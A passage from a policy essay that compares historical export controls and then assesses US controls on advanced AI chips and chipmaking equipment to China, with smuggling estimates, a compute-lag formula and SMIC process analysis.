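Goswami also sorts controls by how much of the supply chain the imposing countries hold and how well they cooperate. He rates nuclear technology high on both and expects controls of that kind to work best. When the United States limited India's access to supercomputers, it had strong control of supply but little cooperation from other countries. The governments in the Australia Group, which coordinate controls on biological and chemical materials, cooperate well but control little of the supply. He rates encryption low on both and calls controls on it "more posture than actual constraint".

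The cases do not fit this grid very well. Encryption users waited years, while nuclear suppliers leaked designs and parts to the countries that most wanted them. Goswami counts Iraq in the 1980s as a complete success for the suppliers, although Western companies sold Iraq centrifuge components. He also describes the supercomputer controls as mostly unilateral, which leaves out the American agreement with Japan.

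Still, agreement among suppliers matters. After the Korean War, CoCom shortened its lists in 1954, 1957 and 1958 while the United States kept a longer list of its own. According to Gallagher and colleagues, American companies lost sales because of the difference, which also reduced whatever security the controls provided. The rules for reaching agreement can also keep items off the lists. Kilcrease explains that any CoCom member could veto another's request for an exception, so a member had a reason to keep an item off the list if it hoped to sell it one day. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, any member, including Russia, can block an addition to the lists.

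An agreement among suppliers can also fail to cover new suppliers such as Pakistan and North Korea, whose trade Braun and Chyba call "second-tier proliferation". The satellite rules kept Chinese rockets out of most of the Western market without an agreement, because nearly every satellite maker used American parts. A single country can therefore enforce controls alone if it supplies a part that every competing product contains.

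A dominant share of production is not enough to make a control effective. When China limited exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010, it produced most of the world's supply of these metals, which electronics makers need. According to Goswami, Japan reduced its dependence within five years by finding other suppliers and developing recycling and substitute materials. He thinks China's strength came more from processing the ores and accepting the pollution than from owning the deposits. Rare earths are one of the few well-known cases in which the United States was the target of a control, or shared the target's position, rather than imposing it.

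Nearly everyone in this debate recommends narrow controls. A short list is easier to enforce, and allies accept it more readily. CoCom in the 1960s and the original list of about ten supercomputers support this advice. But a short list can still reach too many countries. The 1999 satellite law covered only one industry but applied to customers everywhere. The 2014 reform removed much of the harm by exempting close allies while keeping the ban on China.

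Narrow lists are also hard to keep narrow, as CoCom's history shows. According to Kilcrease, once officials distrust a whole country, almost any buyer there can look dangerous.

### The Maryland framework

*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, the University of Maryland report by Gallagher and colleagues, uses two criteria to assess controls on a technology. A control is feasible if it has a reasonable chance of preventing misuse without serious practical problems, and desirable if it reduces security risks without needless harm to other interests.

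Three features mainly affect the feasibility of controls: whether the technology is hardware or software, how hard it is to make, and how far it has developed and spread. Four others mainly affect their desirability: the extent of the technology's civilian use, the kind of disruption it causes, who has a stake in it, and its scientific promise.

Gallagher and colleagues applied the framework to five technologies, including quantum computing and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They judged controls both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic weapons, and only to keep them from countries that do not yet have them, because China and Russia were already too far advanced. They acknowledge that their placement of each technology was partly subjective.

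They did this mapping separately from their history of past controls, and mostly before it, so the history is not a test of the framework. Applying the three feasibility features to the five older cases gives a rough test.

| Case | Feasibility implied by the framework | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc embargo | Mixed: goods that were hard to make, but with suppliers in many allied countries | Much leakage, and probably some delay |
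| Centrifuges | Fairly high in 1960, then falling as industry improved elsewhere | Much the same |
| Encryption | Low: software that many people could write | A delay of years for ordinary users |
| Supercomputers | High in the 1980s, low by the late 1990s | Much the same |
| Satellites | High: complex goods from a few makers | Little leakage, but a clear cost |

The framework roughly matches the record in four of the five cases, and its separate question about desirability explains why the satellite control was harmful even though it was feasible. It gets encryption wrong because it does not consider whether most people get a program from a few large companies. It also has no separate feature for the target's ability to absorb technology, so it does not separate Libya from Sweden, although Gallagher and colleagues warn that controls are harder to apply to a near-equal.

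They also compare denial with what they call cooperative management, in which countries agree on rules for using a technology and let others check that they comply. Their main example is the 1968 nuclear treaty. They find this approach weaker than some would like but more lasting than denial, which they consider "a stopgap solution at best". The comparison probably overstates the advantage of cooperation, because most of the treaty's members did not want a bomb, while export controls have to work against the few governments that do.

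### Is a few years' delay worth the damage?

In *The End of Export Controls*, James Lewis gives the best-known general argument against controls. Lewis ran the technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which published the paper, and helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement. He argues that when a government withholds a dual-use product, other countries build or find a replacement. That government's companies then lose customers, often for good, and with them part of the lead that the control was supposed to protect. He thinks this happens faster now than in the Cold War because the American and Chinese economies are closely connected.

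The mechanism he describes is more convincing than his examples. He writes that strict controls drove most American machine-tool makers out of business, but Japanese competition had already hurt the industry. He calls the satellite makers' losses permanent, although the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue had recovered by 2013. In the later article for CEPA, he says American software companies beat their foreign competitors once the encryption limits ended, which suggests the harm to sales was mostly temporary. He also argues that restrictions on processors in the early 2000s prompted China to make its own. The timing is plausible, since the first ShenWei chip appeared in 2006, but the United States was loosening its limits at the time, and China had been building its own supercomputers since 1978.

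One example in the same article supports Lewis's argument better. The United States refused to sell Turkey armed drones, and Turkey developed its own, which are cheaper and now sell widely. Lewis says American refusals also created competitors in Israel and China. Israel is a doubtful example, since it was already supplying drones to the US Navy in the 1980s.

Gallagher and colleagues offer broader evidence of damage. American goods exports fell from 8.2 percent of national output in 1980 to 5.2 percent in 1986, while the Reagan administration was tightening export controls. Most of that fall probably had other causes. The dollar rose steeply until 1985, which made all American exports more expensive abroad, including goods that needed no licence.

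Defenders of controls can accept that controls cause losses and still think the controls worthwhile. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1958 that such measures should weaken another country's military enough to justify the losses at home, including any loss of military strength. By that standard, lost sales have to be weighed against the military effect on the rival. A delay of a few years can be worth a great deal if something decisive happens in the meantime, as it did in Libya and in the Soviet Union, which collapsed while it was still behind in computing.

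Defenders of controls can rarely show the benefit. A 1983 study for Congress, which Kilcrease quotes, concluded that every export control policy has "undeniable costs" and "uncertain benefits". Lewis accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but thinks this never gives an advantage that makes up for the damage. Defenders reply that controls are meant to raise a rival's costs and worsen its products. The two sides disagree mostly about the size of these effects, and neither has good figures for it.

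Lewis is less opposed to controls than his title suggests. He would keep the bans on arms sales to China, the controls that slow weapons programmes in Iran and North Korea, and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. He objects to controls on most dual-use goods, especially those that companies make and sell in huge numbers. The satellite and encryption cases give some support to that narrower claim.

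Krige and Daniels think both sides oversimplify the history by assuming that the purpose of a control is to hold back a rival. From the 1970s, they write, the system's main goal was to keep the United States at least one generation ahead of competitors as well as enemies. When Japan's chip industry overtook America's in the 1980s, officials began to treat commercial strength as part of national security. In 1999, the year satellites returned to the munitions list, the Commerce Department's William Reinsch warned that a second-class commercial satellite industry would mean a second-class military one. On this view, lost sales harm security as well as the economy.

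Governments have also used controls to bargain. According to Gallagher and colleagues, Reagan let China launch American satellites in return for limits on its missile sales to Iran. Presidents Nixon and Carter approved selected exports to win concessions from Moscow. A control that delays nobody may still be useful for bargaining if the target wants the item and the government is willing to sell it. This makes the record harder to judge, since a president who trades away a control weakens the delay on purpose. Delay still matters, because officials usually justify controls to the public as a way to keep dangerous technology from rivals.

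### What five cases cannot show

The United States imposed or led the control in all five cases. It had unusual advantages, such as making parts used in almost every satellite and having a software industry that supplied the world, so another country might get different results. Kilcrease says her 20 cases also centre on the United States, and defends this choice because it has used economic pressure more than any other country.

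The features also occur together. Centrifuges are physical, hard to make well and of little civilian interest, and their suppliers mostly agreed on controls. Encryption software was close to the opposite on every point, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. Eight features, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, so five cases leave nearly all the combinations untested. Anyone who chooses features after reading the cases will find some that seem to explain the outcomes.

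The cases are also not independent of one another. The Clinton administration made the main decisions on encryption, supercomputers and satellites within about four years, under pressure from many of the same industries. China was a target in several of the cases.

Failures are also overrepresented, because controls that work rarely make the news. The jet engine controls that Lewis mentions, for example, have had no scandal like Toshiba's. A sample of famous cases therefore probably makes controls look worse than they are, especially on leakage and backfire.

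### Checks for a new case

Six features survive this comparison. Each can be checked before the outcome of a control is known.

1. Other suppliers. List the companies that can make the item or a good substitute, and the governments that could stop them. If any company outside the agreement can sell in quantity, expect substitution, unless its product contains a part that only the participants make.
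2. The number of sellers and units to watch. A control on a few large companies can hold even for software. Expect leakage if thousands of dealers sell the item or anyone can download it.
3. The performance that the target needs. Estimate when uncontrolled goods will reach it. After that date the control can cause no further delay.
4. Tacit knowledge. Find out how long an experienced company takes to start the same production in its own foreign subsidiary, with every document available. If it takes years, leaked samples and plans will not quickly give the target a working industry.
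5. The target's record. Look at how well it has mastered similar technology that it could buy freely, and when its own programme began. A good record points to a short delay. If the programme is older than the control, the control did not create it.
6. Sales to friendly countries. Calculate what share of the controlling country's sales the rule covers outside the target, and whether those customers can buy elsewhere. If the share is large and they can, expect the control to damage the country that imposes it.

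## Advanced AI chips and China, 2022 to 2026

AI chips look easier to control than most of the goods in the five older cases. They are processors that do vast numbers of simple multiplications at once, and developers use them both to train models and to run them for customers. Unlike PGP, they are physical goods, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged.

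A company training a leading model also needs tens of thousands of AI chips working together, whereas China's nuclear weapons academy could get by with a few ordinary processors from dealers. A few hundred banned chips add almost nothing to a country's total computing power, or compute, so a control can leak and still deny the target most of what it wants.

The controls are harder to enforce because many companies around the world buy, install and resell servers containing these chips, so officials have far more owners to watch than they did with the supercomputers of the 1980s. A developer in Beijing can also use a chip without importing it, by renting one in Malaysia over the internet.

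### Chips designed to fit the rules

Before October 2022 the United States aimed its computing controls mostly at particular buyers, such as the supercomputing centres it refused Intel chips in 2015. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to sell any buyer in China a chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's best products, the A100 and H100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which did AI calculations about as fast as the originals but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

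DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used H800s to train the models that startled investors in January 2025. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, argues that DeepSeek could buy the chips legally only because the restrictions came too late.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed the gap a year after its first rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the limit on connections between chips and set new limits on a chip's total speed and its speed relative to its size. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed but kept fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had legally shipped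 over a million chips made for the Chinese market.

American policy then changed three times in 2025. In April the Commerce Department began to require licences to export the H20 to China. In July it lifted the restriction, but the Chinese government started restricting imports of the chip. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has better memory.

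The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January 2026. The default had been to refuse licences for such chips, but officials would now judge each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory was below a set speed. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

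The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half of what its maker had shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment, and the exporter had to list any customers in China and several other countries who would use the chips remotely. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make in 2026.

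Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that far fewer H200s, only about 40,000, had reached mainland China by November. The American conditions may explain part of the shortfall, but Beijing was also steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

### The rule on renting

Renting banned chips was legal because the Bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy a banned chip for its own data centre in Singapore, but it could rent the same chip there from an owner who was not Chinese. Guidance of May 2026, described in Tolomia's *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (2026), repeated that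 the licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered firms wherever they operate, but did not restrict renting.

In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department released an interim final rule to stop large-scale GPU renting. It took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until January and officials may revise it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the main parts.

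Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Compute is significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips, a very small share of what a leading developer uses. Data centres that work as a linked whole are counted together, so operators cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several of them. The requirement also applies if an operator changes the use of chips it already has.

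Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems are exempt. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is close to its effect, but the rule requires the licence for moving or using the chips. Wiley Rein notes that the Bureau's old position on remote access survives in a narrower form.

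The second part covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries or move them within them, unless the buyer has American headquarters or an American ultimate parent and the exporter reports the transaction. So an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need.

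The rule also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government had never enforced. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), credits the text of the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS still has to enforce it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

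### How many chips got through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It concludes that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

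Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing in 2024 and 2025, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The second multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an amount for buyers who don't use sellers. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000.

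Both figures are uncertain. The quarter is a guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. Two alleged cases make up almost 90 percent of the reported chips. In one, prosecutors have charged people connected with the American server maker Supermicro. In the other, Nvidia's auditors could not at first find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, had imported. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of them. If Nvidia is right, the supply-side estimate is too high.

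Other estimates are similar but add little confidence. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, including Grunewald, estimated that 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the same researchers' method for its count of sellers, so the three estimates share many assumptions.

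SemiAnalysis says in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity ended up in China, not counting the reduced chips that Nvidia designed for that market. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, or a smaller number of newer chips with more total computing power. This is above Epoch AI's middle estimate but within its range, and it covers a period longer by most of a year.

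SemiAnalysis gets the figure from a commercial database that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go. More chips leave the factories than data centres outside China report having, and the firm concludes that much of the difference went to China. Outsiders cannot check the database, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports the conclusion with public trade figures. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Part of that gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it shipped them, and the figures also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and only servers full of AI chips cost that much.

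Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar mismatch. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. SemiAnalysis sells chip data and argues against a ban on renting, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many chips arrived illegally, except that a startling number attracts subscribers.

None of these counts includes chips rented abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called renting a "path of least resistance" for restricted companies. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was already using large numbers of chips abroad. Smuggling and renting can overlap. According to Chinese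 financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Both channels narrowed in November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had required 51 percent of its overseas partners' customers to be non-Chinese, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had jumped to $2.8 million. After the new rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related data centres.

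### Compute shares and the gap between models

Leakage has not brought China close to the United States in AI compute. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises an Epoch AI study of customs records. The United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 percent. It has 18 percent of the chips, but many of them are weak, partly because the rules barred stronger ones. For example, China spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the 2025 restriction, but Epoch AI estimates that they provided only as much compute as 220,000 H100s.

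The 10 percent probably includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's April report estimated that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9 percent in total. Chinese-made chips have not closed the gap either. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the biggest American site.

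Chinese developers have complained about this shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote much of theirs to research. These developers all want more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But DeepSeek also had a commercial reason not to advertise its model's weaknesses, so its admission deserves some weight.

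The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in computing power. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. That comparison relies partly on a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. Such votes are weak evidence of how well models handle long, difficult tasks, and they can't be converted into a lead in months. The figure also predates the models that both countries released in the autumn.

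Despite DeepSeek's early success, the strongest public models in late 2026 were American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the full gap was probably wider. Chinese developers, however, led in open-weight models, which anyone may download. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes their focus on other kinds of progress partly to constraints on the industry and partly to government policy.

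### From a compute gap to a time gap

A simple formula turns a difference in compute into a delay. It uses effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year. A rival has one part in *R* of the leader's and grows just as fast. The rival trails by the time *L* that it takes the leader to grow by a factor of *R*. This means that *g* to the power *L* equals *R*, so

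*L* = ln *R* / ln *g*

If *R* is 5 and *g* is 10, the lag is 1.61 divided by 2.30, or 0.70 years, which is about eight months.

The value of 10 for *g* is close to recent experience. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A common estimate is that better methods also make each unit of compute about three times as useful every year, which gives a combined factor of about 10. But growth may be slowing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If methods keep improving at the same rate, *g* would be about 7.5.

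The American and Chinese shares of 72 and 10 percent give an *R* of 7.2, but leakage changes this number. Suppose China has 100 units of compute inside its borders, 33 of them smuggled. If smuggled and rented chips make up half of everything Chinese companies use, those companies must rent about another 33 units, for a total of 133. Counting the rented units lowers *R* to 5.4. Without smuggling or renting, China would have had 67 units and *R* would be 10.8.

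| Assumption | R | g | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 5 | 10 | 8 months |
| Chips in China, including smuggled ones | 7.2 | 10 | 10 months |
| The same, plus chips rented abroad | 5.4 | 10 | 9 months |
| No smuggled or rented chips | 10.8 | 10 | 12 months |
| Chips in China, with slower growth | 7.2 | 7.5 | 12 months |

On these figures, leakage has saved Chinese developers less than four months. Under the formula, small increases in a rival's compute barely change the lag, because each doubling closes the gap by 3.6 months. The million H200s that the January rule might have allowed would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by about half and cut the lag by about two months. The 40,000 that arrived cut the lag by about three days.

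The controls caused only part of China's lag, because China would have trailed somewhat without them. The Soviet lag likewise did not measure the effect of CoCom. If China would have had a third of American compute under free trade, which is only a guess, it would have been six months behind, and the controls have added about three months. If it would have had half, the controls have added about five months.

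Several things that the formula leaves out could change the answer in either direction.

- It assumes equal growth, but the American share has been rising. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year and the rival's eightfold, the lag would lengthen by more than a month every year.
- It compares countries, while companies train models. A government that gathered its chips in one place could match a richer country that spread them over five competitors.
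- A rival can learn from the leader's published research and from its models' answers, so it need not pay for every discovery again.
- It says nothing about quantity of use. Two countries with equally good models are not equal if one can run five times as many copies, for research, for its armed forces or for paying customers.

The last of these may matter more than the lag, because as models do more of the work in AI research, a country with less compute can run fewer of them for that research.

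### Do the controls work?

Those who think so can point to the compute shares, the testimony of Chinese developers and the black market. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if enough chips were leaking through to meet demand. The prices also suggest that Chinese companies would have bought many more chips without the controls. The Institute for Progress adds that the failures came largely from weak and late rules. Companies stockpiled parts before restrictions began, and the first rule let Nvidia sell the H800 for a year. On this view, the rule on renting corrects a mistake, and the results so far understate what firm controls could do.

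American companies were also spending far more on data centres than their Chinese competitors, which would have produced a large American share even without controls. Nobody has separated the effect of this spending from the effect of the controls.

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. DeepLearning.AI's *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* says they "backfired", because the Chinese government told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. It is less clear that the controls caused this, since Beijing issued the directive shortly after Washington had loosened its restrictions, and the drive for self-reliance was older than the chip bans. The Institute for Security and Technology found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to change that drive. This counts against the American argument that selling chips would keep China dependent, and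 it also suggests that lifting the controls would not undo any effect they had had. The controls may still have sped up the drive by showing Chinese companies that foreign supplies could stop suddenly.

Patel and colleagues make a more specific case against the ban on renting. They argue that when Chinese developers rent chips outside China, American companies earn the profits, American officials can see some of what the developers are doing, and Washington can cut them off almost immediately. The developers also have less reason to switch to Chinese chips, and they publish much of their work, which American start-ups use. Patel and colleagues do support some restrictions, especially on chipmaking equipment.

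The argument is good if the aim is to influence Chinese developers but weak if the aim is to delay them, because a developer that rents an H200 for a year can train as good a model as one that owns it, and keeps the model if access is later cut off. How much the American government learns from rented data centres is not public. The rule may also change where Chinese companies do their computing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis expects them to do more of their training at home and run the finished models abroad.

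The two sides also disagree about how much a delay of a few months matters, and estimates of smuggling cannot settle that disagreement. Some expect AI systems to become decisive for military or economic power within a few years, so they think a nine-month delay could mean China arrives too late. Others expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, so they think nine months hardly matters and worry more about lost markets and angry allies.

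### The six checks

Some of the features that held up in the comparison of older cases fit this case better than others. Few companies outside the controls can supply a good substitute, which makes delay more likely. Almost all the best chips depend on American designers and on TSMC, and the main exceptions are from Chinese makers such as Huawei, whose output is still small.

Nvidia is one company, but its chips pass through many others before anyone switches them on. With so many owners to watch, leakage was likely, and it happened. In this respect AI chips are more like the servers that companies resold in the 1990s than the encrypted web browser. In response, the new rule makes data centre operators responsible as well, and there are fewer of them than resellers.

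How much chip performance a buyer needs depends on its aim. A weapons laboratory needs a fixed amount, but a developer trying to match the best American model needs more as that model improves. Uncontrolled chips therefore never catch up with the developer's needs, and the control does not become obsolete on its own. But if the concern is a particular dangerous AI ability, China will still reach it, later by roughly the lag in the table.

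Tacit knowledge does little to keep China from using advanced AI chips, because using them takes much less skill than making them and China has plenty of engineers who can use them. Nvidia employs some of these engineers to develop its own hardware and software. China's record in computing also suggests that a long delay was never likely. It built a supercomputer in 1983 and the fastest publicly ranked machine in 2026.

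The check on friendly countries gives the most reason for concern. Until November 2026 the controls applied mainly to sales to China, although the 2023 rule also covered some other countries. The new rule makes five more countries, most of them on good terms with Washington, ask permission for chips that their own companies want. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis had by early December counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, though some may return once operators get their licences. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that Beijing also threatened to retaliate.

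The satellite rules of 1999 did damage in the same way, but satellite buyers in Canada and the Gulf could turn to European makers, while a Malaysian data centre has no other source of comparable chips in large numbers. It can wait for a licence, give up its Chinese customers or lease the building to an American company. It would have another option only if China's chip industry had good chips to spare for export.

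## Chipmaking equipment and China's own chip industry

China has few good AI chips to spare because it cannot yet make enough for itself. One reason is that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. In the long run these controls may matter more than the limits on Nvidia's products, because a country that can buy the machines can eventually make its own chips.

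### How machines differ from chips

A few smuggled chipmaking machines can matter more than thousands of smuggled chips, because the machines go on making chips for years. Suppose a machine that prints circuits on silicon discs, called wafers, makes two million exposures a year. If each wafer needs 40 exposures and holds 20 working AI chips, the machine can serve 50,000 wafers a year, or a million chips. One machine would not be enough on its own, since a factory also needs hundreds of others.

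Chipmaking machines are easier to track than chips because there are few of them and they need constant maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. Suppliers therefore know where their machines are and can stop maintaining them, as American suppliers did when they left Fujian Jinhua. Nvidia chips, by contrast, keep working even if Nvidia withdraws support.

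Controls on chipmaking machines take effect more slowly than controls on chips, because the machines a factory already has keep working. They also carry a larger risk of backfiring, since a country that learns to build its own machines no longer depends on foreign suppliers of either machines or chips.

### Where the chokepoints are

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light.

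Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not allowed it. ASML also holds about 98.7 percent of the immersion market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). It may still sell China many immersion machines and needs a licence only for the more advanced ones (van Gerven, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, 2026). American and Japanese companies lead in most other equipment, such as machines that deposit thin films on a wafer and etch them away. American companies also lead in chip-design software. The remaining chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

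Design software has been the weakest of these chokepoints. The United States restricted the tools for advanced chips in 2022. In 2025 it imposed much wider limits, then lifted them in under two months as part of a trade deal that also covered Chinese rare earths. Huawei remained cut off, but it built its own tools with Chinese partners and has released a series of phone chips since 2023.

### What SMIC can make

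SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was shipping 7-nanometre chips by mid-2022, a few months before the October controls. Names like "7-nanometre" now refer to a generation of technology rather than the size of any part of the chip. SMIC made these chips with DUV machines by multipatterning, which means printing a single layer in several passes. It has since refined the process twice. The latest version, called N+3, appeared in late 2025 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip.

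Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open the Kirin 9030 for SemiAnalysis and measured about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than in TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which uses some EUV. To reach that density, SMIC had to print the finest wires with quadruple patterning, where TSMC needs only double patterning. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment. TSMC's more recent N3P process has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice as many.

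The gap is wider in speed and power use. A small, low-power core in one of Apple's chips does integer calculations 20 percent faster than the Kirin's best core and uses 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Huawei was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process until the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020, and its 2025 flagship phone chip is still less dense than its 2020 one. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), a separate teardown, also found N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

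SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Tom's Hardware quotes a TechInsights analyst who expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3. The numerical estimates are for the older N+2 process and are weak. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports a 30 percent yield for Huawei's AI chips at the end of 2025, based on an excerpt from a bank's report posted on social media. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, still considered N+2 China's most stable advanced process in 2026.

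A larger die, or piece of silicon, is more likely to contain a defect, so yield, the share of dies that work, falls with size. In the simplest model, yield is *e*^(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area. Huawei's 2025 AI chip used two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. A yield of 30 percent at that size implies 0.18 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's 2026 chip uses dies of about 4 square centimetres, and at the same defect rate 48 percent of them would work. A wafer would then give about 1.7 times as much usable silicon, which may be why Huawei shrank its dies. The gain could be smaller, because the new chip uses the N+3 process, which may have more defects.

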